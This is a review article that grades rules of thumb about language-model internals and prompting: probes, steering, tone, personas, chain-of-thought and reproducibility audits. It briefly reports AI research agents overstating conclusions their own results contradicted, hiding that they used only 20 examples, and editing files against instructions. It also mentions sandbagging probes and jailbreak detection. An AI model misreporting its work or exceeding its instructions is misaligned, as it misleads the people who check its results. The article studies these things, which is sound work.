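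Adding autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options did not improve results on average. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. There was also no average gain with few examples, or with far more of one class than the other. Validation scores are unreliable when the labels are wrong or the text changes, so the probes were compared directly under those conditions, and logistic regression beat the autoencoder probe on average.

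A feature can be narrower than its label. A feature for mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, the share on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only the last token. Once the comparison included an attention probe that could also use the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni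 and colleagues call the results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen in training. Some test prompts contained harmful text but made an innocent request, such as repeating the text in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the test set.

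Single autoencoder features did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 of them fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. AUROC barely fell on familiar prompts but fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder seems to have discarded some of the relevant information. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

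Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment shows. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a claim about autoencoders. A fairer test, he said, would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may rely on. The DeepMind side replied that detecting harmful intent is a useful task, and if a linear probe can do it and an autoencoder can't, that still counts against the autoencoder.

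Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something like the test Marks wanted, but with a language model in place of a person. The model ranked eight features by their relevance to the task, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of three datasets, this improved AUROC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost in moving to that text. The defence is reasonable, but the little evidence available doesn't suggest a large hidden advantage.

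Autoencoder features did help reveal flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for detecting harmful prompts was a question-mark feature, because only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of the final probes, so the linear probe benefited too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar errors in two public datasets, but they could then also find those errors with logistic regression.

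Neel Nanda makes a similar distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a later talk about his DeepMind team's work. He says sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but perform worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders' low steering scores in *AXBENCH* are consistent with this. The grade is moderate rather than high because Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both large probing studies, and both studies relied mainly on the same Gemma model.

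### Reading and steering

The fourth rule would save a lot of work if true, because training a probe at every layer takes much less effort than steering at every layer. *Activation Steering in 2026* contains a partial counterexample. Mitra could read sandbagging at layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B, but found that steering the model before layer 10 "almost always degraded output quality". This casts some doubt on the rule but doesn't test it directly, because Mitra doesn't report trying to steer sandbagging itself at layer 4.

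Kwon did run the test. The table shows how well a probe could detect whether the sender wanted praise or criticism, and how often steering at the same layer made the model withhold feedback from people who wanted praise.

| Model | Layer | Probe accuracy | Feedback held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Unsteered | – | 65% |
| | 11 | 76% | 60% |
| | 24 | 100% | 67% |
| | 28 | 99% | 100% |
| | 33 | 98% | 88% |
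| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | – | 57% |
| | 10 | 99% | 77% |
| | 14 | 100% | 83% |
| | 27 | 100% | 87% |

On Qwen, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there did almost nothing, while steering at layer 28 worked every time. Steering at layer 28 also raised the share from 70% to 100% when Kwon chose the layer and strength using half the objects and tested on the other half, so the result wasn't just luck in picking the layer.

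The Llama results are less clear. Kwon counts layer 10 as readable but not yet steerable, because the margins of error with and without steering overlap. But steering there raised the share by 20 points, and with only 60 messages, an overlap doesn't rule out an effect. The clear counterexample therefore comes from one researcher and one small model, which is why the grade is low.

The choice of direction may matter as well as the layer. A difference-of-means vector at layer 24 of Qwen failed, and at higher strengths it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon succeeded with the probe's own weights at layer 30, but didn't test the two changes separately. The successful vector also suppressed wanted feedback, cutting it from 77% to 7% on Qwen2.5-3B for people who had asked for criticism.

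Some concepts are also easier to control than others with the same procedure. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used probes to find the most readable directions for several response styles at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, then strengthened or weakened those directions. The model's use of Chinese and emoji was easy to change, while refusal, frustration and the use of capital letters were harder to control.

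A direction that works for a probe may not work for steering, because a probe only needs the two groups to differ along that direction, while steering has to change the activations that the remaining layers use to produce the reply. Good separation can still help shortlist layers. Hundia and colleagues used it this way, then steered at every layer on their shortlist before choosing one.

### The linearity of the residual stream

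The last rule is that reading a direction from the residual stream, or adding one to it, is natural because the stream is a sum of the layers' outputs. John Hewitt, who co-invented control tasks, objects to this reasoning in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*.

Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the vectors that successive layers add to the starting vector h₀. After the last of n layers, the stream is

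hₙ = h₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Now add a steering vector v after layer q. If the later layers carried on as before, the final activation would simply be hₙ + v. But those layers compute their results from the stream, which has changed, so they add different vectors, marked here with a prime:

h′ₙ = h₀ + c₁ + … + c_q + v + c′_(q+1) + … + c′ₙ

The new vectors depend on v in a complicated way, because each layer rescales its input by an amount that depends on the whole activation and contains a small non-linear neural network. Attention also brings in information from other tokens.

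Even when a layer only adds to the stream, the effect of steering may not be proportional to its strength or the same for every prompt. Suppose the stream is a single number, and the next layer adds three times the amount by which it exceeds 2, and otherwise adds nothing. If the stream starts at 1, the output without steering is 1. Steering by 1 raises the layer's input to 2 and the output to 2, a change of 1. Steering by 2 raises the input to 3, and the layer adds another 3, so the output is 6, a change of 5. Doubling the steering strength has multiplied its effect by five. On another prompt, where the stream starts at 0, steering by 2 changes the output by only 2.

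Hewitt also objects that if steering were justified because activations are weighted sums of the layers' outputs, it would be justified in every neural network. Even in a network with no residual stream, each activation is such a sum, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on all the others.

The same objection applies to the logit lens, which DoLa uses. The lens's readings of earlier layers would be guaranteed to be meaningful only if the path from the middle of the model to the end were linear.

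Hewitt accepts that adding a vector often changes high-level behaviour in the intended way, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that work like this. That is a hypothesis about what models learn, so it needs support from experiments rather than from a diagram of the architecture. Small additions have roughly proportional effects, as in the approximation a·Jv that Venkatesh and Kurapath used, but the same is true of any smooth function.

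Exact linearity does exist at the very end of the model. After the final rescaling, each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and the model turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. If u(z) holds the weights for token z, adding a·v at this point gives

new p(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(a·u(z)·v)

This has the same form as the formula Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for their simplified model. Here a given vector does change the relative odds of any two tokens by the same factor on every prompt, but no layers remain to turn that change into more than a preference for certain words.

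## Which prompting rules hold up?

Asking a model to work step by step still helps on problems that take several steps, if the model would otherwise answer immediately. Offering it a tip, threatening it, or being polite or rude to it has no dependable effect on accuracy. Expert personas don't reliably make answers more accurate either, though they often make longer answers more detailed.

| Rule | Verdict | Evidence grade |
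|---|---|---|
| A tip or a threat makes answers more accurate | Contradicted | Moderate |
| A polite (or rude) tone makes answers more accurate | Contradicted | Moderate |
| "Think step by step" improves reasoning | Supported within limits: helps most when the model would otherwise answer at once | Moderate |
| An expert persona makes factual answers more accurate | Contradicted as a general rule, though a few models gain | Moderate |
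| An expert persona adds depth to longer answers | Supported within limits: true of most models tested, with losses elsewhere | Moderate |
| An expert persona works by bringing out expert knowledge | Untested | Ungraded |

Of these rules, "an expert persona brings out expert knowledge" is the most specific about a model's internals. It assumes that the model has knowledge it doesn't normally use, and that a phrase like "you are a world-class physicist" changes its activations so that it uses that knowledge. Most tests measure only the accuracy of the answers. If accuracy doesn't rise, that counts against the rule, but a rise wouldn't confirm the explanation, because the persona might just have made the model write more.

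### Tips and threats

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this and similar advice in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, a report in the Wharton School's Prompting Science series.

The study compared a plain question with eight variations, including "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and the promise of a trillion-dollar tip, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science test, 25 times under each of the nine prompts, for a total of 4,950 answers per model and prompt. The models also answered 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question.

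There was no meaningful overall effect. On GPQA, five of the 40 differences from the plain question were statistically significant. One was a four-point difference for "This is very important to my career!" on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The test could therefore have detected a general benefit of more than a few points.

Some of those five differences are probably luck. The author calculates that 40 comparisons at the usual 5% level should produce 40 × 0.05 = 2 false positives on average, even if no prompt has any effect. Five or more would occur about 5% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because all eight comparisons for a model share one set of baseline answers. If a model happened to do badly on the baseline, every variation would look better. Four of the five differences came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a shared baseline can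 cause that kind of clustering.

On MMLU-Pro, ten of the 40 differences were significant, so luck is a poor explanation for the results. One prompt variation was a fake email warning that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly every time. Both Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of the question, which is the obvious cause of two of the significant differences.

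Another variation raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by almost ten points. It told the model that it was an expert at academic questions who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, mentioned a predecessor killed for careless work, and offered a billion dollars for success. This mixes a persona, a threat and a reward, so the result doesn't show which part worked. In a later Wharton test, the same model gained about nine points on MMLU-Pro from a plain "engineering expert" persona, so the story about the mother may have been unnecessary.

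The grade is moderate because all the evidence on tips comes from this one group, and the newest model it tested dates from April 2025. Tips could affect current models differently.

### Large swings on single questions

Meincke and colleagues also found that accuracy on individual questions could change a lot. On GPQA, a prompt variation raised accuracy on one question by as much as 36 points and lowered it on another by 28. They conclude that prompts can affect accuracy on particular questions, although nobody can predict which.

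A second calculation by the author suggests that these swings may be chance. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard error of the difference between two prompts, each tried 25 times, is

√(p(1 − p)/25 + p(1 − p)/25)

The standard error of the difference is largest when p = 0.5, at √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.14, or 14 points. A swing of 36 points is a change of nine correct answers out of 25. If every question were a coin toss, about three of the 198 would swing at least that far, up or down, in any one comparison. Most questions aren't coin tosses, which lowers the expected number, but the researchers had 40 comparisons in which such a swing could appear. Rerunning only the extreme questions would show which swings were real.

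The series' first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), is harder to dismiss. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on each GPQA question 100 times per prompt. For GPT-4o, replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" changed accuracy on single questions by up to 60 points in either direction. With 100 trials per prompt, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points, so a 60-point change is more than eight standard errors.

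That calculation assumes independent trials, but the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. Repeated answers then tend to be alike, so 100 of them may carry less information than 100 independent answers would. A swing of this size is still probably real.

The difference between polite and commanding prompts may still have little to do with manners. The study used one wording of each, and a model that gives two options nearly equal probability might switch its answer after any small change in the prompt. Gains and losses balanced out across the whole test, whereas removing the formatting instruction lowered overall performance.

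### Polite and rude prompts

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025), a small study, seemed to show that rude prompts improve accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and ran each version ten times on GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") to 84.8% for very rude ones ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?").

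A difference of four percentage points on 50 questions is two questions. The significance tests compared ten runs of the same 50, so they show that the difference recurs on those questions but not that it would appear on others.

The advantage of rude prompts nearly disappeared in a later test on the same questions. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) report that in a February 2026 rerun, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. The neutral prompt, which had previously ranked in the middle, came last.

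The follow-up also used 570 questions from MMLU and added two tones, flattery and threats. Two models were very sensitive to tone. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with neutral prompts but 71.2% with threats, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranged from 60.5% with flattery to 73.0% with polite prompts. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026) tested the same four models in seven tones on a 570-question MMLU set, again with ten runs. This time each model's best and worst tones were only 0.8 to 3.0 points apart. The table gives the differences from both tests in percentage points.

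| Model | Very rude minus very polite, May | Very rude minus very polite, July | Threat minus neutral, May | Threat minus neutral, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −2.3 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | −0.8 | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −5.6 | −0.5 | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The effect of a threat changed direction on three of the four models. A reader who saw only the May results would have concluded that they should never threaten GPT-5-nano and always threaten Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither rule held in July.

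Two changes to the experiment might explain this. Kumar and Dobariya wrote new prefixes of similar length for every tone, and they told the models to write out their reasoning, where previously they had asked for a single letter. Writing out the reasoning may help a model recover from a distracting opening. Because both changes were made at once, we can't tell from the two tests which mattered.

Tone had a larger effect on answer length. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used an average of 1,222 tokens after the neutral prefix and 2,195 after the polite one, which matters to anyone who pays by the token. Some of these differences probably come from instructions in the prefixes rather than their tone. The rude prefix included an instruction not to "give any extra text", and GPT-4o's answers were shortest after it. A polite request for a short answer might shorten answers just as much.

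### Thinking step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, often with the phrase "Let's think step by step". It has a clearer rationale than offering the model a tip, because later steps can use results the model has already written down. A model that answers at once has to do all the computation before its first token.

How much the phrase helps depends on what the model does without it. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models on grade-school mathematics problems:

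| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, tends to write out its steps unprompted, while Llama often doesn't. On a problem about mixing drinks, it began with "16 liters", worked its way to the correct answer of 15, then kept writing and returned to 16.

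An older form of the technique first shows the model several worked solutions. This lowered Mathstral's accuracy to 74.2% at best but raised Llama's to about 80%. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style and format of the examples distracts a model that already reasons well.

Newer models are still much more accurate when they reason first than when they answer immediately. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 967 questions that each combine four steps. One question asks which party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, and the model has to solve a small counting problem to find that number. Chain-of-thought raised multiple-choice accuracy from 49% to 71% for GPT-5.4, from 55% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 45% to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These figures mainly measure the benefit of reasoning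 rather than of asking for it, so a user whose chatbot already reasons by default can expect a much smaller gain.

More detailed instructions may add nothing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had models plan chemistry experiments to work out how a reaction proceeds. Spelling out four reasoning steps in the prompt did not clearly change accuracy for any of nine models. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano consistently wrote worse code with chain-of-thought prompts, possibly because the written plan duplicates planning the models already do. The grade is moderate because the large gains recur across groups and model families, but it is still hard to predict when the technique will do harm.

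Chain-of-thought also depends on what the model knows, because it helps the model combine facts but doesn't supply missing ones. Gu and colleagues asked each of the four steps as a separate question. When a model could answer all four, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy on the combined question by an average of 21.9 points. When it got three of the four wrong, the gain disappeared.

### Expert personas and accuracy

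The claim for expert personas is more ambitious, because the persona is supposed to make the model's answers more accurate. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth Wharton report, traces the advice to guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggest openings such as "You are a world-class Python developer".

They tested 12 prompts on six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They again ran 25 trials per question, using 198 GPQA questions and 300 MMLU-Pro questions in engineering, law and chemistry. On GPQA, no expert persona reliably helped any model, even when its field matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". On MMLU-Pro, all five expert personas modestly helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, but none significantly helped the other five models.

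Personas with little knowledge did often lower accuracy, and all three (a layperson, a young child and a toddler) hurt o4-mini's performance on GPQA. So a prompt can make a model perform below its ability, but that doesn't mean another prompt can raise it above its usual level. If a model already uses what it knows when asked plainly, an expert persona has no unused knowledge to draw out.

Assigning a persona from the wrong field can also cause refusals. With such a persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 trials per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

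The Wharton baseline already included a weak persona, since the standard system prompt told every model that it was "a very intelligent assistant". The results therefore show that adding a specific expert persona to this general compliment made little difference. Two studies of open models used other comparisons and disagree about the direction of the effect. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short persona and to 66.3% with a long one. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small gain on MMLU for the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, from 84.1% to 85.6%. Smaller models changed little or got slightly worse.

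The grade is moderate partly because of this disagreement. But none of these studies found the broad improvement that the advice is supposed to bring, and a user can't tell in advance whether a given model will be one of the exceptions.

### Expert personas in longer answers

Multiple-choice tests don't measure most of what people use personas for. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that personas matter less for facts than people once assumed but are "still immensely useful" because they change the kind of response a user gets.

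In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini and had another model score the answers out of five. A simple expert persona raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the clarity score from 4.90 to 4.72. The overall average hardly changed. Personas chosen to suit the question helped slightly when the user wanted advice, for example about chest pain, but did worse than no persona when the user wanted a concept explained.

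Ji, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) extend this to newer models in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They collected real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, then ran each with and without the role. They also added constraints that a program could check, such as a word count or a ban on commas. The table shows the role's effect on five of their eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

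| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Strict instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

In one case, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about detecting sepsis turned a generic plan into one with specific methods and a warning about giving fluids to patients with brain injuries. But the losses in the last column are large and occurred in every model. Adherence fell more for constraints on the answer's content than for constraints on its format. Answers to prompts with a role also tended to include more unsupported details, such as statistics that looked invented, mostly because the answers were more elaborate.

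The gains in depth are less certain than the losses in meeting constraints, because a program checked the constraints but a Qwen model judged the depth. All four Qwen models in the study gained 18 to 20 points, while no other model gained more than 11, so the size of the gain may depend on the judge. It is fairly certain that depth improved, since judges from other companies also found an average gain on a sample of the answers, and the gain remained after a correction for length.

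Personas can also affect safety. Hu and colleagues found that a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks refused on one jailbreak test from 53.2% to 70.9%. They also report that personas improved scores for writing and information extraction but lowered them for coding. There are better grounds for using a persona to get a particular tone or more caution than to get correct facts.

### What a persona changes inside the model

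Research on how models represent personas internally is still limited, according to *Many Are My Names* (2026), which examines personas with sparse autoencoders. The closest studies suggest that a persona can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing the internal property a user might expect it to change.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and the model took on the identity in every test. They then used a linear probe for truth to check whether claims the character would have believed now registered as true. Prompting changed what the model said but had little effect on its representation of truth, although false claims the character would have accepted scored as less false than other false claims on the same topics.

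The study shows that convincing role-play is weak evidence of a deeper change. It doesn't test whether a persona makes expert knowledge more available, because its characters held outdated beliefs.

A persona prompt and a steering vector may also produce similar effects through different activations. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), persona prompts changed the emotional warmth of the models' replies but often barely moved the activations along the direction that steers warmth.

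Zhuang and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how uncertain a model's prediction was at each layer, with and without an expert persona. The difference stayed near zero in the early layers. In the later layers, it fluctuated widely in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models but stayed small in the 14-billion-parameter one. They argue that the larger model understands the role better, but the same result would appear if the persona had less effect on that model. Uncertainty about the next token also doesn't reveal which knowledge the model is using.

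A more direct test would start with questions that a model answers correctly only when it has the persona. Researchers could copy activations from those runs into runs without the persona, one layer at a time, and check whether the model then answers correctly. They would also need to repeat this with an unrelated persona of the same length. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison using only the models' answers, and in models trained to reason, the matching expert did no better than a random one. If the copied activations worked equally well for both personas, the benefit would come from the extra text and not from expertise.

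## How reliable is the published record itself?

Published findings about model internals are reliable enough to test folklore against if the reader checks what each study measured instead of relying on its summary. Audits have found that about half of the claims they examined can be read as stronger than the evidence for them, and that published code often has broken or missing parts. None of the audits measured how many findings are false. In one careful replication, the main results recurred on the original models, but one central result nearly disappeared on a newer model.

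### Wording that goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They placed each claim's method and wording separately on the causal ladder and recorded a gap when the wording was on a higher rung. Using a probe to conclude that a model "encodes" a concept, for example, counted as a gap of two rungs.

Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. In a typical one-rung case, researchers replace an activation, see the behaviour change and claim to have found "the circuit" for it, although other parts of the model might produce it too. Gaps were as common in the body of a paper as in the abstract, so the shortness of abstracts doesn't explain them.

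Language models did most of the classification. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main figures, and seven models then classified the same claims from identical instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Their target, set in advance, was 0.6, and agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording.

The share of claims coded as having a gap ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large. Even with Claude Opus 4.5 itself, the share was only 42% when the coding used a fixed prompt instead of an interactive session. "About half" is therefore a fair summary, but the coding isn't precise enough to justify the decimal in 53.5%.

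Strong wording may also be a convention. Joshi and colleagues point out that many researchers write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from". Their coders also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When they excluded the gaps that rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47%. One of their examples is a paper whose authors claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm a model had learned. The wording went beyond the method, yet several other groups have replicated the findings.

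The audit could have shown whether overstated claims fail to replicate more often. The coders looked for replications in citations, GitHub issues, forum posts and authors' retrospectives. They scored a claim 0 if others had replicated it, 0.5 for a partial replication and 1 for a failed one, and marked it "NA" if they found no attempt. But the paper gives no totals for these codes, and the part of the analysis script that would tabulate them is switched off.

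Someone checking a rule of thumb can read a paper's methods to avoid being misled by its wording. If researchers write in an abstract that a direction "controls" refusal, but their experiment consisted of adding that direction at layer 14, the study supports a claim only about adding it at layer 14 on similar prompts.

### Unstated assumptions

Even the right type of experiment can fail to support its conclusion. Economists call a condition that must hold before a measurement can support a causal claim an "identification assumption". Suppose doctors vaccinate half a village and compare the two halves. The comparison measures the vaccine's full effect only if vaccinating one person doesn't protect the neighbours. If it does, the unvaccinated half will be healthier too, and the vaccine will look less effective than it is.

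*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions behind causal claims made with the main methods of studying model internals. In one of these methods, activation patching, researchers copy all or part of an activation from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. To conclude that the model normally relies on what they copied, they have to assume that copying it doesn't activate a pathway that is usually inactive.

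An invented example shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks whether a text is about a man or a woman, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for all ordinary text, but would change the answer if it moved. The model gets its real answer by some other route. Text A has the activation (1, 0) and text B has (−1, 0). A researcher suspects the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2, and replaces A's component along u, which is 1/√2, with B's, which is −1/√2:

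(1, 0) − √2·u = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second number has moved from 0 to −1, which changes the answer, so the researcher concludes that the model reads gender from the diagonal direction. In ordinary text, however, the second number never changes. Lin and Liu cite a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues that demonstrated such illusions in real models.

Steering studies have similar assumptions, such as that the score measures the intended behaviour. A sycophancy score doesn't measure sycophancy when the steered model's answers are empty.

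None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section stating its identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the causal claim. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the claim, and both were critiques of existing methods. These counts can't show how common the problem is, because the papers were hand-picked and only one person coded them.

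The researchers then had two people code 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. This result adds little, because such a section would normally be in the main text, and the coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders also agreed poorly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Either 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on the rule for settling disagreements.

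A paper can also state its assumptions without giving them their own section. The audit is better evidence that the field has no custom for reporting assumptions than that its researchers ignore the problem.

### Rerunning the code

Joshi and colleagues, like Lin and Liu, judged what researchers had written. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system called MechEvalAgent that also runs the code. It compares the plan, code and conclusions, then runs each block of code. A fresh session of the same AI repeats the experiment without seeing the original report, and another agent checks whether the new numbers are within 5% of the originals. The system also tests whether the finding holds on a new model or new data, with up to three attempts to find a suitable one.

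Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 research outputs. People had written only ten of them, including the code for function vectors, a method that Da Silva and colleagues later tested on many more models. An AI research agent had produced the other 20, of which half repeated known studies and half explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Over 90% of the 30 outputs had at least one reproducibility failure.

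This figure is less alarming than it sounds. The system applied up to 11 reproducibility checks, including one for redundant code, and an output failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. Suppose each check had an independent 80% chance of passing. The share of outputs with at least one failure would then be 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%. Pass rates across all the checks, including those for coherence and generality, were similar for the three types of output:

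| Type of output | Checks passed | Outputs reporting statistical uncertainty | Agreement with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent repeating a known study | 75.0% | 0 of 10 | 86.4% |
| AI agent exploring an open question | 75.7% | 0 of 10 | 80.5% |
| Written by people | 78.9% | 6 of 10 | 80.5% |

The AI-written outputs can't account for the whole problem. "Over 90%" of 30 means at least 28, so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories also had a reproducibility failure.

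Many of these failures came from broken or missing code, which prevents others from checking a finding but doesn't make it false. One human-written repository, on how models track people's beliefs, contained a notebook that wouldn't open. Another, on erasing concepts from models, lacked the code for its probe analysis and for its tests against attacks.

A rerun that gives a different number is more worrying. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun produced 0.72. The agent did not disclose that it had used only the first 20 examples. Other agents drew conclusions that their own results contradicted. One wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit it had found scored −4.2% of the model's normal performance.

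Bai and colleagues describe contradicted conclusions only in AI-written research. Their examples from human-written repositories are of code that is missing or doesn't run, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to how many published findings are wrong.

MechEvalAgent seems to be a useful but imperfect judge. Human experts found 87 problems in the outputs it evaluated. The system caught 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had not. Some of the extra problems reflect different readings of the checklist, since the system and the experts agreed about redundant code in only 30% to 40% of cases. The system also sometimes edited files despite instructions to leave them alone. Running the code helped, because versions that couldn't do so agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time. Each output had only one human judge, who was also an author of the paper.

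In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system of the same name even less to work from. It received a claim from each of 16 recent papers on model internals and had to design and run its own test without access to the paper or its code. Three human experts gave its work average scores of 83% to 92% on four aspects.

The experts based those scores on the quality of the experiments, for example whether the data were adequate and whether the conclusions matched the numbers. A careful test that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it gave a plausible reason for the difference. The scores are good evidence that AI systems can run such tests competently, but they don't show what share of the 16 papers' claims held up.

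The comparison with other systems also suggests caution about failed replications. On the same claims, the AI Scientist system scored 31 to 38 points lower than Mechanist, mainly because it struggled with missing software and unfamiliar file layouts. A failed replication by such a system would be weak evidence against the original finding.

### A replication on a newer model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' 2024 study of how models handle false statements. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Apple", the correct answer it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. Working mainly with GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, Ortu and colleagues had concluded that a few attention heads in the later layers determine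 the outcome, mostly by promoting or suppressing the copied word.

The code was available, but it was spread across several versions, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they worked. The replicators also found an error in the data. Ortu and colleagues had written that they kept only prompts the model completed correctly when the false statement was absent. Without that statement, Pythia correctly completed 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts, but GPT-2 correctly completed only 5,179 of its 10,000.

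The main findings recurred on both models after the replicators filtered the prompts properly, so the faults in the code and data had not produced them. Ortu and colleagues had also concluded that factual information is stored at the subject of the sentence, here "iPhone", but neither the original results nor the new ones supported this for Pythia.

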